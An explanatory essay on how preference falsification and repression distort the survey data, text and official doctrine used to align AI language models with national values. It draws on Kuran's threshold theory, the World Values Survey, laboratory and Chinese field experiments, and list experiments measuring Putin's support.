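# Preference falsification and repression as distortions of the national values used to align AI

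## How national values are measured and used in AI systems

Developers, governments and researchers now try to align AI language models with the values of particular countries and to measure how closely the models match them. They infer these values from opinion surveys, text published by a country's people, or government doctrine. Any of these sources can misrepresent what people think. Where the state, neighbours or colleagues punish dissent, some people voice opinions they do not hold, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification.

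*What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (Truex, 2025) reports that about 95 per cent of Chinese respondents said they supported Xi Jinping, the country's leader, when researchers asked them directly. The same researchers found only 65 to 70 per cent support when they used a method that conceals each person's answer. Truex, a political scientist at Princeton, thinks that surveys almost certainly inflate support for the ruling party, but that the support is still broad. A developer who wants a chatbot to reflect "Chinese values" could tune its answers about Xi to match the 95 per cent figure accurately, but would still have to decide whether that figure or the lower one represents Chinese values. The standard surveys of values supply only figures obtained by asking people directly.

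### The World Values Survey

In a cross-national value survey, researchers ask samples of adults in many countries the same questions and compare the answers. The best known is the World Values Survey (WVS), which has covered almost 120 societies since the political scientist Ronald Inglehart started it in 1981. Interviewers ask about topics including religion, work, family, gender, politics and foreigners. Governments, the World Bank and the United Nations use the data.

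A non-commercial association based in Europe runs the World Values Survey, according to the survey's *WVS Association (WVSA)* page. In each country, a principal investigator raises money locally and carries out the fieldwork with the common questionnaire, under central supervision, according to the survey's *Funding Partners* page. The Center for Public Opinion Research at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did the fieldwork for China's most recent completed round, in 2018. A public university was therefore collecting opinions about the government it answers to. This need not have compromised the survey, but respondents might well have noticed the university's tie to the government.

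The World Values Survey's written rules for its seventh wave (2017 to 2022) are strict. The survey population covers everyone aged 18 or over who has lived in a private household in the country for the past six months, regardless of citizenship. Most countries need an effective sample of 1,200, meaning one as precise as a purely random sample of 1,200 people, and large and varied countries such as China need at least 1,500. A scientific committee reviews each sampling plan before fieldwork starts. Most interviews are face to face. National teams must translate the questionnaire into every language spoken by at least 15 per cent of the population. No minority language in China is close to that threshold.

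In China, survey interviewers questioned 3,036 people and entered their answers on a computer, according to the World Database of Happiness' *European/World Values Survey (2021)* entry. Researchers used a multi-stage sample, drawing areas at random, then smaller areas within them, and so on down to the person. The World Values Survey (2023) has deposited the resulting data file, which has 348 variables, in a public catalogue. The variables include confidence in the government, the importance of God, whether divorce is justifiable, and whether the interview took place in private.

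The 2018 sample left out Tibet and Xinjiang, as Pew Research Center's *Appendix C* (2023) shows. This excluded most Uyghurs and many Tibetans, two groups with unusually bad relations with the Chinese state. Survey rules allow such omissions. The national team at WVS Indonesia describes a requirement to cover at least 95 per cent of a country's population, with some latitude to drop small regions for practical reasons. Researchers often correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, but weighting cannot help when a group is missing altogether. Truex has never seen a survey that represented Tibetans or Uyghurs adequately.

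Truex describes how odd the interview can seem to people the survey does reach. A stranger knocks, asks about income and family, then asks "Do you trust the Chinese Communist Party?" and types the answer into a tablet. The respondent does not know where the answer goes. Truex says that he has never heard of anyone getting into trouble over a survey answer in China, but the respondent does not have that reassurance.

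### From answers to a point on a map

To compare countries, researchers turn each answer into a number and average the numbers. The question on confidence in the government has four possible answers, scored from 1 (none at all) to 4 (a great deal). The Chinese average was 3.32 in 2013 and 3.44 in 2018, according to a chapter by Alfred Wu, Eduardo Araral and Biao Huang in *China as Number One?*, edited by Zhong and Inglehart (2024).

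Very different sets of answers could produce an average of 3.44. For example, 44 per cent of people could have a great deal of confidence and everyone else quite a lot, or 72 per cent could have a great deal and the other 28 per cent not very much, the second-lowest answer. If twelve respondents in every hundred gave an answer one step higher than before, the mean would rise by 0.12, as much as it rose between 2013 and 2018. It would rise by the same amount whether those twelve had come to think better of the government or had become more careful about what they said. Wu and his co-authors suggest two plausible causes, better public services and Xi's anti-corruption campaign, and also warn that studies like theirs tend to overestimate trust.

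The Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, named after Inglehart and his colleague Christian Welzel, compresses the data much further, to one point per country. It uses factor analysis, a statistical technique that groups questions whose answers rise and fall together into a few underlying scales. Zhong and Inglehart report that two such scales accounted for over half of the differences between countries on dozens of questions in data from 43 countries in the 1990 wave. Later waves produced the same two scales. Researchers now compute a country's position from ten survey questions.

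The vertical scale runs from traditional values at the bottom to secular-rational values at the top. People in countries near the bottom attach more importance to religion and respect for authority, and disapprove more of divorce, abortion and homosexuality. The horizontal scale runs from survival values on the left, where people put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values on the right, where they give more weight to individual autonomy, gender equality and tolerance of outsiders. These names are interpretations of a statistical pattern, and the researchers who maintain the map have not always described it in the same way. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) announcement, for example, explains the horizontal scale as independence from obligations to kin.

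Zhong and Inglehart place China in a Confucian-influenced cluster that includes Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Only 3 per cent of Chinese respondents call God very important in their lives, which is consistent with China's high position on the vertical scale. Half hold what Zhong and Inglehart call materialist values, which belong to the survival side. This is a larger share than in any of the world's cultural zones as a whole.

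A single point on the map does not show how much people within a country differ. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between chatbot replies that leaned towards one end or the other of the two scales. The average person in each country was near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four corners. Choosing a chatbot's reply differs from answering a survey, so these results do not correct the map. They do suggest that a single set of values describes a country only roughly, even where people have no reason to fear an interviewer.

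### How a language model takes on a country's values

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first stage of training, engineers have it predict each next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the words that did come next more probable. The resulting base model can write a plausible continuation of almost any text. Its continuations follow the patterns in the training text, so if most of that text on a subject expresses one view, the base model will tend to express it too.

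Fine-tuning turns the base model into an assistant. Engineers train it further on examples of good answers, and then usually on people's ratings. In the standard method, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, engineers sample several replies to the same prompt, ask people which they prefer, and train the model to produce more replies like those. In their example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." One population may prefer a reply that mentions the comfort of faith, and another may prefer a secular one. The model can learn this difference from the ratings only if the sampled replies include both kinds, and often they do not. When Zhang and colleagues tested 21 leading models in English, nearly all the scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression corner of the map, a range that covered only 41 per cent of the human scores. A government or company outside that corner has an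 understandable reason to want a model with different values.

Alignment is the work of making a model behave according to chosen values or intentions. Aligning a model to a country's values means making its answers resemble those that the country's people would give or approve, on matters where countries differ. National values reach a model by three routes, and each supplies a different kind of evidence about what people's answers would be.

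A developer can condense a country's survey answers into a value profile, usually the share of people who chose each option, and then instruct or train a model to match it. Researchers also use such profiles to score models built by others. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 studies that used standardised questionnaires to examine the values in models, nine of which drew on the WVS. Its experiments compare models with the populations of six countries, including China and Iran, and use the average answer or the spread of answers as the "ground truth". That term is accurate for how people answered the WVS, but applying it to what Iranians value assumes, among other things, that respondents answered truthfully.

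National values also enter a model through its pretraining text, whether or not the developer has any country in mind. The model picks up regularities about a society from what people have written in its language. Kazemi and colleagues, whose work Libovický summarises, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o reproduced a society's WVS answers better when more digital text existed in the society's main language. Error rates were five times higher for languages with little text. The content of that text also matters. People write for an audience, and in some countries censors remove part of what they write while state newspapers add a great deal.

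Finally, a government can prescribe values by rule. China's 2023 regulations on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold the "core socialist values", a list of principles that the Communist Party promotes. Developers can comply with this requirement without knowing what the public thinks.

### Private preferences, public preferences and official values

An imaginary schoolteacher in a Chinese city has little confidence in the government but tells an interviewer that she has quite a lot. She teaches from a textbook that presents the whole nation as standing behind the Party. Her low confidence is her private preference, which is what she would express if no one could reward or punish the answer. Her public preference is what she tells the interviewer, says to colleagues or posts under her name. The textbook sets out official values, which are those that a state declares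 to be the nation's and promotes or enforces.

If a teacher in China shades her survey answer because she fears the consequences of an honest one, she falsifies her preference. If she says "don't know" instead, she censors herself, and the data lacks her opinion rather than recording a false one. A colleague may give the same shaded answer and mean it, but nothing in the survey data would distinguish the two teachers. Many Chinese people have seen their incomes grow enormously under the present system, and Truex cites growth in personal income as an important driver of support.

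Survey targets consist of public preferences, as does most of what individuals publish online. Official values enter a model through rules and state-written text, and they can also enter through surveys. The economist Yasheng Huang, whom Truex quotes, has found that Chinese respondents sometimes treat a questionnaire as an exam and try to guess the standard answer. A developer who tunes a model to such answers is training it on official doctrine while believing it to be public opinion. None of the three routes (rules, text and surveys) gives direct access to private preferences.

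Public preferences are informative and should not be discarded as noise. Truex prefers the term "expressed support" for the Party, and he argues that it matters in its own right because open affirmation by the public helps keep the regime in power. A model that predicts what people in China will say to a stranger has learned something true, but it is a mistake to label that prediction as what they believe.

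The problem is most acute in authoritarian countries, where citizens cannot remove their rulers in free elections and the state restricts or punishes open opposition. Authoritarianism is a matter of degree. Freedom House, an American organisation, has experts score each country from 0 to 4 on 25 indicators, such as how it elects its legislature and what political rights minorities have. Zhong and Inglehart note that China ranked 145th on the 2018 scores among the 159 countries with more than a million people, while Japan and Taiwan, which have similar basic values on the cultural map, ranked 12th and 22nd. A country's position on the map is therefore a poor guide to how safe its people are when they answer the survey questions behind it.

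People in democracies also have reasons to hide their views. An employee in Ohio or Lyon with an unpopular view on immigration or religion runs little risk of arrest, but may lose friends, customers or a promotion, and so may give an interviewer a socially acceptable answer instead. In China, peer pressure exists alongside state pressure, and Truex mentions it as one reason respondents may overstate their support for taking Taiwan by force. State and social pressure can distort an answer in the same direction or in opposite directions, and social pressure matters more on many questions about family, faith and sex.

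## Why people publicly voice preferences they do not hold

Kuran's theory of preference falsification describes what the schoolteacher gives up, and what she gets in return, when she tells an interviewer that she has quite a lot of confidence in the government. He published the first version in 1987, applied it to revolutions in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) and expanded it into a book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*, in 1995.

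### What a person weighs before speaking

In the full version of the theory, someone deciding what to say in public weighs three kinds of utility. Intrinsic utility is the benefit she gets from the outcome, such as living under a better government. Reputational utility comes from how other people react to what she says, and it can be negative if they shun her or call the police. Expressive utility is the satisfaction of saying what she thinks, which she loses whenever she falsifies her preference.

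In his *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies* (1996), the economist Eric Rasmusen describes a man answering a question on a scale from 0 to 100. The man wants the outcome to be 30 and would feel most honest saying 30, but the people around him would treat him best if he said 70. He may say 30 if he cares little about his reputation, or 70 if he cares little about honesty and doubts that he can affect the outcome. More likely, he will say something in between.

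Intrinsic utility usually plays no part in the decision. The teacher's answer to the interviewer will not change who governs China, so her wish for a different government, however strong, gives her no reason to voice it. Her decision then depends on how she weighs her reputation against her integrity.

Gordon Tullock, an earlier theorist of revolution, also assumed that people choose sides for personal gain and ignore the public good, but he left out integrity. In his model, a supporter of the Shah of Iran would have changed sides as soon as he stood to gain from it. Kuran points out that some of the Shah's supporters held out at great risk even after he fell in 1979. This makes sense if changing sides meant a greater loss of integrity for them than for lukewarm supporters. In his own model, Kuran treats private preferences as fixed, though he argues elsewhere that public discourse gradually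 reshapes them.

### The point at which a person speaks out

Kuran's 1989 version has only two positions, support for the government and support for the opposition. Let S be the share of the public that visibly supports the opposition, and let x be a person's private preference, from 0 (she wants everything the government stands for) to 1 (she wants everything the opposition stands for). Backing the opposition brings her a reputational reward F(S), which grows as the opposition grows. Backing the government brings her f(1 − S), which shrinks as the opposition grows. N is what she gets from integrity, and it is larger the closer her public position is to her private one. She backs the opposition when

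F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

As S rises, the left side rises and the right side falls, so the two sides are equal at most at one value of S, which is her threshold. The higher x is, the lower her threshold.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that publicly supporting either the government or the opposition earns a person ten points multiplied by the share of the public that openly supports the same side, and that complete honesty earns six more. Let S be the opposition's share. A woman who wants everything the opposition stands for gets 10S + 6 if she says so and 10(1 − S) if she hides it. The two are equal when S is 0.2, so she speaks out once a fifth of the public has done so. Someone halfway between the camps has a threshold of 50 per cent, and a wholehearted supporter of the government has one of 80 per cent. Now suppose the government increases its rewards and punishments,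 so that its side is worth fourteen points instead of ten. The woman's threshold rises from 20 to 33 per cent, although her opinion of the government has not changed.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) used thresholds to explain riots and similar events. He noted that each rioter runs less risk of arrest in a large riot than in a small one, and that people differ in how much safety they need before they join. Kuran later applied the idea to political speech and attributed the thresholds to the gap between what people want and what it is safe to say.

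### Ten people with almost the same views

Kuran's best-known example, from his 1991 article on Eastern Europe, *Now out of Never*, is an imaginary society of ten people. Each person has a threshold, the percentage of the society that must visibly oppose the government before that person will too. The thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. The person with a threshold of 0 opposes the government whatever anyone else does, so visible opposition is 10 per cent. The next two people each need to see 20 per cent, so they and everyone after them stay quiet.

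If the second person's threshold falls from 20 to 10 per cent, perhaps because an official has treated her badly, she joins the lone dissenter and visible opposition reaches 20 per cent. That is enough for the third person to join, which brings in the fourth, and so on up to the ninth. Opposition stops at 90 per cent because the last person would never join. Economists call this chain reaction a cascade, or a bandwagon.

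A society can also become far more discontented with no visible effect. If everyone except the first person had a threshold of exactly 20, nine people out of ten would be ready to speak out once they saw two others do it, but they would see only one and stay silent.

| Thresholds of the ten people (per cent) | Average threshold | Visible opposition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 10 per cent |
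| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 46 | 90 per cent |
| 0, then 20 for each of the other nine | 18 | 10 per cent |

The people in the top row could also reach 90 per cent opposition with their thresholds unchanged. If one of the two people with a threshold of 20 dissented for a day, even by accident, the other would see 20 per cent opposition and join, and the cascade would run as before. Once nine people are in opposition, none of them has a reason to go back. This society therefore has two equilibria, or states in which nobody wants to change what they say given what everyone else is saying. Its history determines which one it is in.

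This makes public opinion a poor guide to private opinion. A pollster who could record only public preferences would find 10 per cent opposition in the first society and 90 per cent in the second, although nine of the ten people are identical and the tenth differs only slightly. A developer who fitted one language model to each poll would produce two models that output opposite views of the government for almost the same population. The 90 per cent figure isn't a reliable measure of private opinion either, because the man with a threshold of 80 spoke out only after eight others did and may still privately prefer the government.

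Observing people's actions instead of their statements does not solve the problem, although economists often infer preferences this way. Kuran objects in the 1990 article *Private and Public Preferences* that a person who joins a riot against the government shows only that he would rather riot than not. He may want a new government, or he may fear what the rioters will do to people who stay at home.

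### The revolutions of 1989

Kuran's main case is the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe. Governments that had looked secure for decades fell within months of one another in 1989. In Leipzig, East Germany, crowds of protesters grew from thousands to hundreds of thousands within weeks. Kuran argues that East Europeans had hidden their dislike of communism so well that they misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. Each citizen saw a public that seemed to accept the regime, and reinforced that impression by acting the same way.

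He had already found similar surprises in earlier revolutions. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah left Iran, a CIA study judged his position to be very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the movement against the Shah from exile, said in public that the monarchy was about to collapse, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would survive. As late as December 1978, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired the following April. Early in 1917, Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that men of his age would not live to see Russia's revolution, which began within weeks. These people had excellent information and strong reasons to judge correctly, so their mistakes are good evidence that public behaviour had been misleading. The mistakes are weaker evidence that most people had privately opposed the regime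 for years, because some may have changed their minds during the crisis.

Asking people after a regime has fallen does not reliably show what they privately thought under it. Having supported the regime becomes risky, and Kuran expects those who joined the opposition late to present themselves as long-standing opponents. A survey asking East Germans what they had thought in 1985 would therefore also be prone to falsification, because respondents would be under pressure to hide past support for the regime rather than opposition to it.

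### Silence, politeness and mistakes about others

Whether self-censorship is safer than a false answer depends on how others interpret silence. If a headteacher asks the whole staff to sign a statement of loyalty, the one person who does not sign is as conspicuous as a critic.

Researchers at Northwestern University asked American students about both kinds of behaviour in 1,452 confidential interviews, which Econlib, an economics website, described in 2025. Some 88 per cent said they had falsified their views by pretending to be more progressive than they were in order to succeed socially or academically. When asked about particular topics, 78 per cent said they censored themselves on gender identity. The 88 per cent figure covers students who had ever pretended, so someone who did it once in four years counts the same as someone who does it every day.

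Politeness is harder to separate from falsification. In *Living a Lie* (2018), the economists John Duffy and Jonathan Lafky follow Kuran in excluding white lies, such as praising a friend's dull dinner, on the grounds that falsification requires some sacrifice from the speaker and comes from a wish to conform to what most people seem to want. They also exclude self-deception, since a falsifier knows what she really thinks. Survey answers don't reveal these distinctions. An Iranian who praises the government to avoid embarrassing a courteous interviewer gives the same answer as one who does so out of fear, though a promise of secrecy might change only the fearful person's answer.

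Pluralistic ignorance is a shared mistake about what most other people privately think. On some American campuses, for example, most students were uncomfortable with binge drinking but believed that their classmates approved of it. Such a mistake encourages falsification, because people expect honesty to have worse consequences for them than it would. But people can also falsify their preferences even when they know that everyone around them is doing the same.

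### A laboratory test

Field researchers rarely know anyone's private preference, which makes the theory difficult to test. In *Social conformity under evolving private preferences* (2021), Duffy and Lafky avoided this problem by using payments to give participants a preference. They put 288 students at the University of California, Irvine, into groups of twelve. At the start of each round, every student privately learned whether she was an X type or a Y type. She then chose X or Y, and afterwards saw how many people in her group had made each choice. All twelve began as X types and became Y types one by one. After twenty rounds they started again. The instructions did not mention preferences or lying.

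A student who chose her own type earned $9 times the share of the group that made the same choice. If she chose the other type, she earned $3 times that share in half of the groups and $6.43 times that share in the rest, which made the pressure to conform greater there. Students were paid for two rounds picked at random. If all twelve students in a high-pressure group have become Y types but still choose X, each earns $6.43. Each would earn $9 if they all switched to Y, but a student who switched alone would earn 75 cents.

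Students in low-pressure groups chose against their type about 10 per cent of the time. In high-pressure groups, they did so 24 per cent of the time when types changed on a fixed schedule and 31 per cent when types changed at random times. All twelve low-pressure groups and ten of the twelve high-pressure groups eventually moved to Y. Those ten tended to start later but switched faster once they began. In the second set of twenty rounds, they took one or two rounds on average to go from a quarter of the group choosing Y to everyone choosing it, compared with four or more for the low-pressure groups.

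Members of the other two high-pressure groups kept choosing X almost without exception through both sets of twenty rounds, long after they had all become Y types. One of these groups was on the fixed schedule, so its members could have worked out exactly how many of them preferred Y. Across the experiment, Duffy and Lafky detected no effect of uncertainty about other people's types when they compared groups with the same number of Y types.

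The experiment shows that multiple equilibria can arise among real people as well as in mathematical models. Groups with the same preferences and incentives finished with nearly everyone choosing X in some cases and nearly everyone choosing Y in others. The experiment cannot show how common falsification is in real life, since the researchers used payments to create both the private preferences and the pressure to conform. Losing a few dollars is also very different from losing a job or going to prison.

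### A field experiment in China

*Political Persuasion in the Information Age* (2025), by Raymond Fisman, Yiying Li and Meng Miao, reports an experiment on something closer to ordinary political speech. It took place in September 2023, when China's legislature was taking public comments on a controversial change to a public security law that would have let police detain people for clothing or speech "harming national sentiments". The researchers showed most of their 2,122 respondents one-minute videos circulating on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Some saw a nationalist video supporting the change, some saw a video criticising its vague wording, and some saw one of each. A control group saw no video. The researchers then invited everyone to comment on the law and promised to submit the comments anonymously to the government's website.

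In the control group, 11.4 per cent wrote a comment opposing the change and 5.6 per cent wrote one supporting it. Watching a minute of critical videos raised the share who opposed it by 6.6 percentage points, to about 18 per cent. Watching a minute of nationalist videos lowered that share by 4.8 points, to about 7 per cent, and raised the share who supported the change by 4 points. Respondents who watched one video of each kind commented much as the control group did.

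The videos may have persuaded people, and Fisman and colleagues think they also changed what respondents believed about everyone else. On a scale from 1 to 10, respondents averaged 5.1 when asked whether proposing amendments to the new provision was unpatriotic, and 5.6 when asked whether others would think so. Those who expected harsher judgement from others were less likely to write an opposing comment, even after the researchers controlled for respondents' own views.

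To test this more directly, the team recruited 536 more people and showed each of them either a calm or an emotional version of a nationalist video. The emotional version had been much more effective in the main experiment. This time, respondents learned the true average of other people's views, 5.14, before they could comment, and the emotional version no longer had a detectable advantage. The change from the main experiment was statistically significant for supportive comments. For opposing comments, the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large remaining effect, so the evidence that beliefs about others explain the drop in criticism is suggestive at best.

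The experiment does not fit easily with Kuran's model because the comments were anonymous. Neighbours could not punish the writers for them, and the writers had little reason to fear the state if they believed the promise of anonymity. Fisman and colleagues tested for this fear among 312 new respondents with a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. They found no clear sign that people expected the government to punish critics, although the results do not rule out that up to a fifth did. If reputation was not at stake, respondents must have had some other reason to care what the rest of the public thought.

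### Objections to the theory

Rasmusen suggests that people sometimes follow others because they trust their judgement, as when a party at a Korean restaurant lets one diner order for everyone. If a woman supports the government because her neighbours do, and she assumes they know something she does not, she has learned from them, perhaps wrongly, and is not falsifying her preference. Rasmusen complains that Kuran mentions this kind of learning but never properly fits it into his three kinds of utility. This gap is serious for anyone interpreting a survey, because people who trust the majority give the same answers as dissenters who are afraid to disagree with it.

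He also doubts that expressive utility works as Kuran describes. Many people do not want to express themselves, and some who do may care more about standing out than about being honest. If everyone around them privately favours 30, they may publicly claim to favour 100. In a small group, where one voice can affect the decision, people may also exaggerate to pull the outcome their way. Because dissent can also be false, it would be a mistake to assume that all critical answers are sincere and all loyal ones suspect.

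The social theorist Jon Elster, in his *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies* (1996), stresses the difference between peer pressure and state coercion. Kuran's model combines them in a single reputational reward that depends on how many people are on each side. That suits peer pressure, which weakens as peers change their minds. But a government can punish dissent more harshly as it spreads, which would raise everyone's threshold for dissenting publicly in the middle of a cascade and might stop it.

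The most damaging objection to Kuran's theory is that hidden preferences can explain any outcome after the fact. If a government survives, its opponents' thresholds must have been too high, and if it falls, someone's threshold must have dropped. Since nobody can observe thresholds in advance, neither result counts against the theory. Tom Slee, a writer on technology and politics, describes the same feature of threshold models in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012), where one trigger has little effect and an identical one sets off a cascade. Kuran has also applied the theory widely. In an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, he said falsification helps to explain surprises such as the Arab Spring, the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election.

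Kuran concedes part of this. He wrote in 1989 that once a revolution has exposed a society's hidden conflicts, almost any writer with a little imagination can explain it with almost any theory, including his own. He claims to predict that such surprises will keep happening, but not when or where. He presented the 1989 paper at a conference in March 1988, more than a year before the East European governments fell, so he cannot have designed the theory to fit those events. Still, a prediction that some governments will fall unexpectedly is very likely to come true.

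Duffy and Lafky report that Kuran, in his 1995 book, compares his position to Darwin's. Like Darwin, he cannot rerun history, so he looks for evidence in natural experiments, in which events change the pressure on people but little else. He admits these are "seldom precise enough", because other things usually change as well.

Kuran defines a private preference as what a person would reveal in a secret ballot, so researchers can test his theory more strictly by asking similar people the same question openly and in secret and comparing the answers. Brexit and Trump's election offer a rough version of this test, since people may have voted differently from what they told pollsters, though polls also go wrong because some kinds of voters do not answer them. If secrecy made no difference where open criticism is dangerous, Kuran would be wrong about that country and question, unless people did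 not believe the promise of secrecy. If the gap between open and secret answers grew with the penalty for dissent, his theory would have good support. Survey researchers have now made such comparisons in several authoritarian countries.

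## How far surveys overstate support for authoritarian governments

Survey researchers mostly use the list experiment to compare what people say openly with what they say in secret. Respondents say how many items on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Judith Droitcour Miller introduced the method in a 1984 dissertation, for questions about drug use. Political scientists have since used it to estimate how many Russians and Chinese really support their rulers. Their estimates vary widely, partly because of a flaw in the method.

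### How a list experiment works

In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real* (2023), Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues revisit an experiment they ran in January 2015 with about 1,600 Russians. They randomly split the respondents into two groups. Interviewers showed the control group a list of three politicians, Vladimir Zhirinovsky, Gennady Zyuganov and Sergei Mironov, who led parties that opposed the government mostly in name. The treatment group saw the same list plus Vladimir Putin. Interviewers then asked everyone how many of the politicians on their list they supported.

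The control group supported 1.11 politicians on average, and the treatment group 1.92. Because chance alone decided who saw which list, the treatment group should also have supported about 1.11 of the first three. The rest of their total must come from Putin, and each of his supporters adds exactly one to it. Estimated support is therefore the mean count with Putin on the list minus the mean count without him:

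1.92 − 1.11 = 0.81, or 81 per cent.

When interviewers asked directly, 86 per cent of respondents said they supported Putin. The first list experiment gave an estimate of 81 per cent, and the five-point gap could have been due to chance. A second list, which put Putin beside Stalin, Brezhnev and Yeltsin, gave 79 per cent, and both lists gave much the same results in March. Frye and colleagues concluded that most of Putin's popularity was genuine.

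A man who supports only Zhirinovsky of the four politicians listed answers "one", which doesn't reveal whom he supports. But "none" would reveal that he does not support Putin, and "four" that he does. People may avoid these answers, and researchers call the resulting distortions floor and ceiling effects. In Russia the floor effect is the greater worry, because many Russians dislike most politicians. A frightened man who dislikes all four might say "one" to be safe, which would raise Putin's estimated support. Frye and colleagues found little sign that this had affected their results. Mixing popular and unpopular items helps, because few people would then choose all or none. Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, asked Chinese respondents how many of these they trusted: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police.

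The subtraction gives true support only under two assumptions, which *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) calls "no liars" and "no design effects". "No liars" means that people count the sensitive item honestly, so it fails if a critic of Putin includes him in the count anyway. "No design effects" means that adding the sensitive item does not change how people count the other items. Random assignment guarantees neither. If both hold, and the direct question has the same wording and reaches the same kind of people, the gap between the two results measures sensitivity bias. Sensitivity bias is the error in survey answers that arises because a question is risky or embarrassing.

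Even then, list experiments are very imprecise. Let N be the number of respondents, p the share who truly hold the sensitive opinion, V the variance of the count of harmless items, and C the covariance between that count and the sensitive opinion. With half the respondents in each group, the variance of the list estimate is

[p(1 − p) + 4V + 4C] / (N − 1).

Blair and colleagues calculate the standard error for 2,000 respondents and a p of 0.5, using average values from past experiments of 0.75 for V and 0.025 for C. The bracket comes to 0.25 + 3 + 0.1, which gives a standard error of 4.1 percentage points. Asking the same number of people directly gives a standard error of 1.1 points, and a list experiment would need 28,000 respondents to match that. Nearly all of the list experiment's imprecision comes from 4V, which reflects people's differing opinions of items the researchers do not care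 about.

The 2015 estimate of 81 per cent had a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 70 to 91 per cent. That rules out falsification on a massive scale but not a gap of ten or fifteen points, although the other lists from 2015 also point to a small gap.

### Russia and the Castro test

By late 2020, Putin's support in direct questions had fallen to 63 per cent. Russian security services had poisoned the opposition politician Alexei Navalny that August. The authorities arrested him when he returned in January 2021 and detained many protesters. When Frye and colleagues repeated their experiments between November 2020 and June 2021, the list estimates were 9 to 23 points below the direct answers. One list in February gave an estimate of 40 per cent, which, taken at face value, means that most Russians no longer supported Putin and a large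 minority of the public was hiding it.

The team doubted this reading because of a placebo list they had also run in 2015. The added name was Fidel Castro, the former leader of Cuba, whom Russians had no obvious reason to lie about. When asked directly, 60 per cent of respondents said they supported Castro, but the list estimate was nine points lower. Frye and colleagues attribute the drop to artificial deflation, a tendency to undercount items that gets worse as lists get longer. Undercounting makes any added person look less popular than he is.

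By 2021 the undercounting was much worse. Support for Castro was 56 per cent in the direct question but 34 per cent on the list. The figures were 61 and 39 per cent for Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader who died in 1982, and 30 and 18 per cent for Pavel Grudinin, a businessman who had run for president as the Communist candidate. Nobody knows why the undercounting grew. The polling organisation, the Levada Center, had switched from paper to tablets and had taken over the random assignment from the researchers. The researchers found no fault in the assignment and could not say whether the tablets mattered.

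In June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the team repeated its tests for Putin and Castro. It also tried a second kind of list, with statements such as "I am satisfied with my income level" instead of politicians' names.

| Person added, and the rest of the list | Asked directly (per cent) | List estimate (per cent) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, with politicians | 84 | 63 | 21 |
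| Castro, with politicians | 54 | 40 | 14 |
| Putin, with statements | 84 | 55 | 29 |
| Castro, with statements | 54 | 23 | 31 |

If undercounting lowers everyone's measured support by the same number of points, Castro's gap equals the undercount and the rest of Putin's gap is falsification. With the lists of politicians, the rest is 21 − 14 = 7 points, which would put Putin's real support at 77 per cent. With the lists of statements, it is 29 − 31 = −2 points, which would mean no falsification. Both estimates are very uncertain. Treating the published confidence intervals as independent gives a rough range of −5 to 19 points for the politicians and −15 to 11 for the statements, which is consistent with anything from complete honesty to a substantial amount of lying.

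Undercounting might instead remove the same fraction of each person's supporters. On the lists of politicians, Castro keeps 74 per cent of the support he gets when people are asked directly and Putin keeps 75 per cent, so again there is no sign of falsification. But on the lists of statements, Castro keeps only 43 per cent. Dividing Putin's 55 per cent support on those lists by that fraction would give him the support of 129 per cent of Russians, so undercounting cannot have worked this way on both kinds of list.

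Careless answering alone cannot explain the results either. If some respondents pick a number at random, the list estimate moves towards 50 per cent, whatever the true figure is. This would lower Putin's figure, but it would also raise Grudinin's from 30 per cent, and his fell.

Frye and colleagues think Putin is probably about as popular as he appears in the polls, and that the lists undercount support for every politician. If the lists were accurate, Russians would have to be hiding their dislike of Castro, Brezhnev and Grudinin about as often as their dislike of Putin, which would be odd. They would also have to be quite open about Navalny, whose support was between 15 and 23 per cent on the lists and 20 to 22 per cent in direct questions just after his arrest. But if the lists undercounted Navalny as they undercounted everyone else, he was considerably more popular than he appeared, and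 his supporters were hiding it. The researchers also allow that undercounting may differ from one politician to the next in some unknown way, in which case these lists cannot be used to measure anyone's popularity.

The estimated change over time is more reliable. If the undercounting was the same in June 2021 and June 2022, it cancels out when one year's estimate is subtracted from the other's. Putin's support rose by 15 points in direct questions and by about as much in the list experiments, so the wartime increase looks real.

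List experiments cannot correct for people who refuse to be interviewed. The share of people approached by Levada who cooperated fell from 54 per cent in June 2021 to 43 per cent in June 2022. If critics of the war were more likely to refuse, both the direct answers and the list estimates would overstate Putin's support.

Other researchers used a list to ask about the war itself soon after the invasion. The items in LSE's *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war* (2022) were monthly payments to poor families, legal same-sex marriage, state measures to prevent abortion, and the actions of Russian forces in Ukraine. In an online sample of 3,000 people, 71 per cent supported the war when asked directly, while the list gave an estimate of 61 per cent. The gap was especially large among people who got their news mainly from television. The article claims that the method "solves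 the problem of preference falsification", but that is too strong given the Castro results. Undercounting on the scale found in 2015 would account for nearly all of the ten-point gap. But Frye and colleagues cite a similar online experiment on Putin in which people overcounted, so the true gap could also be larger.

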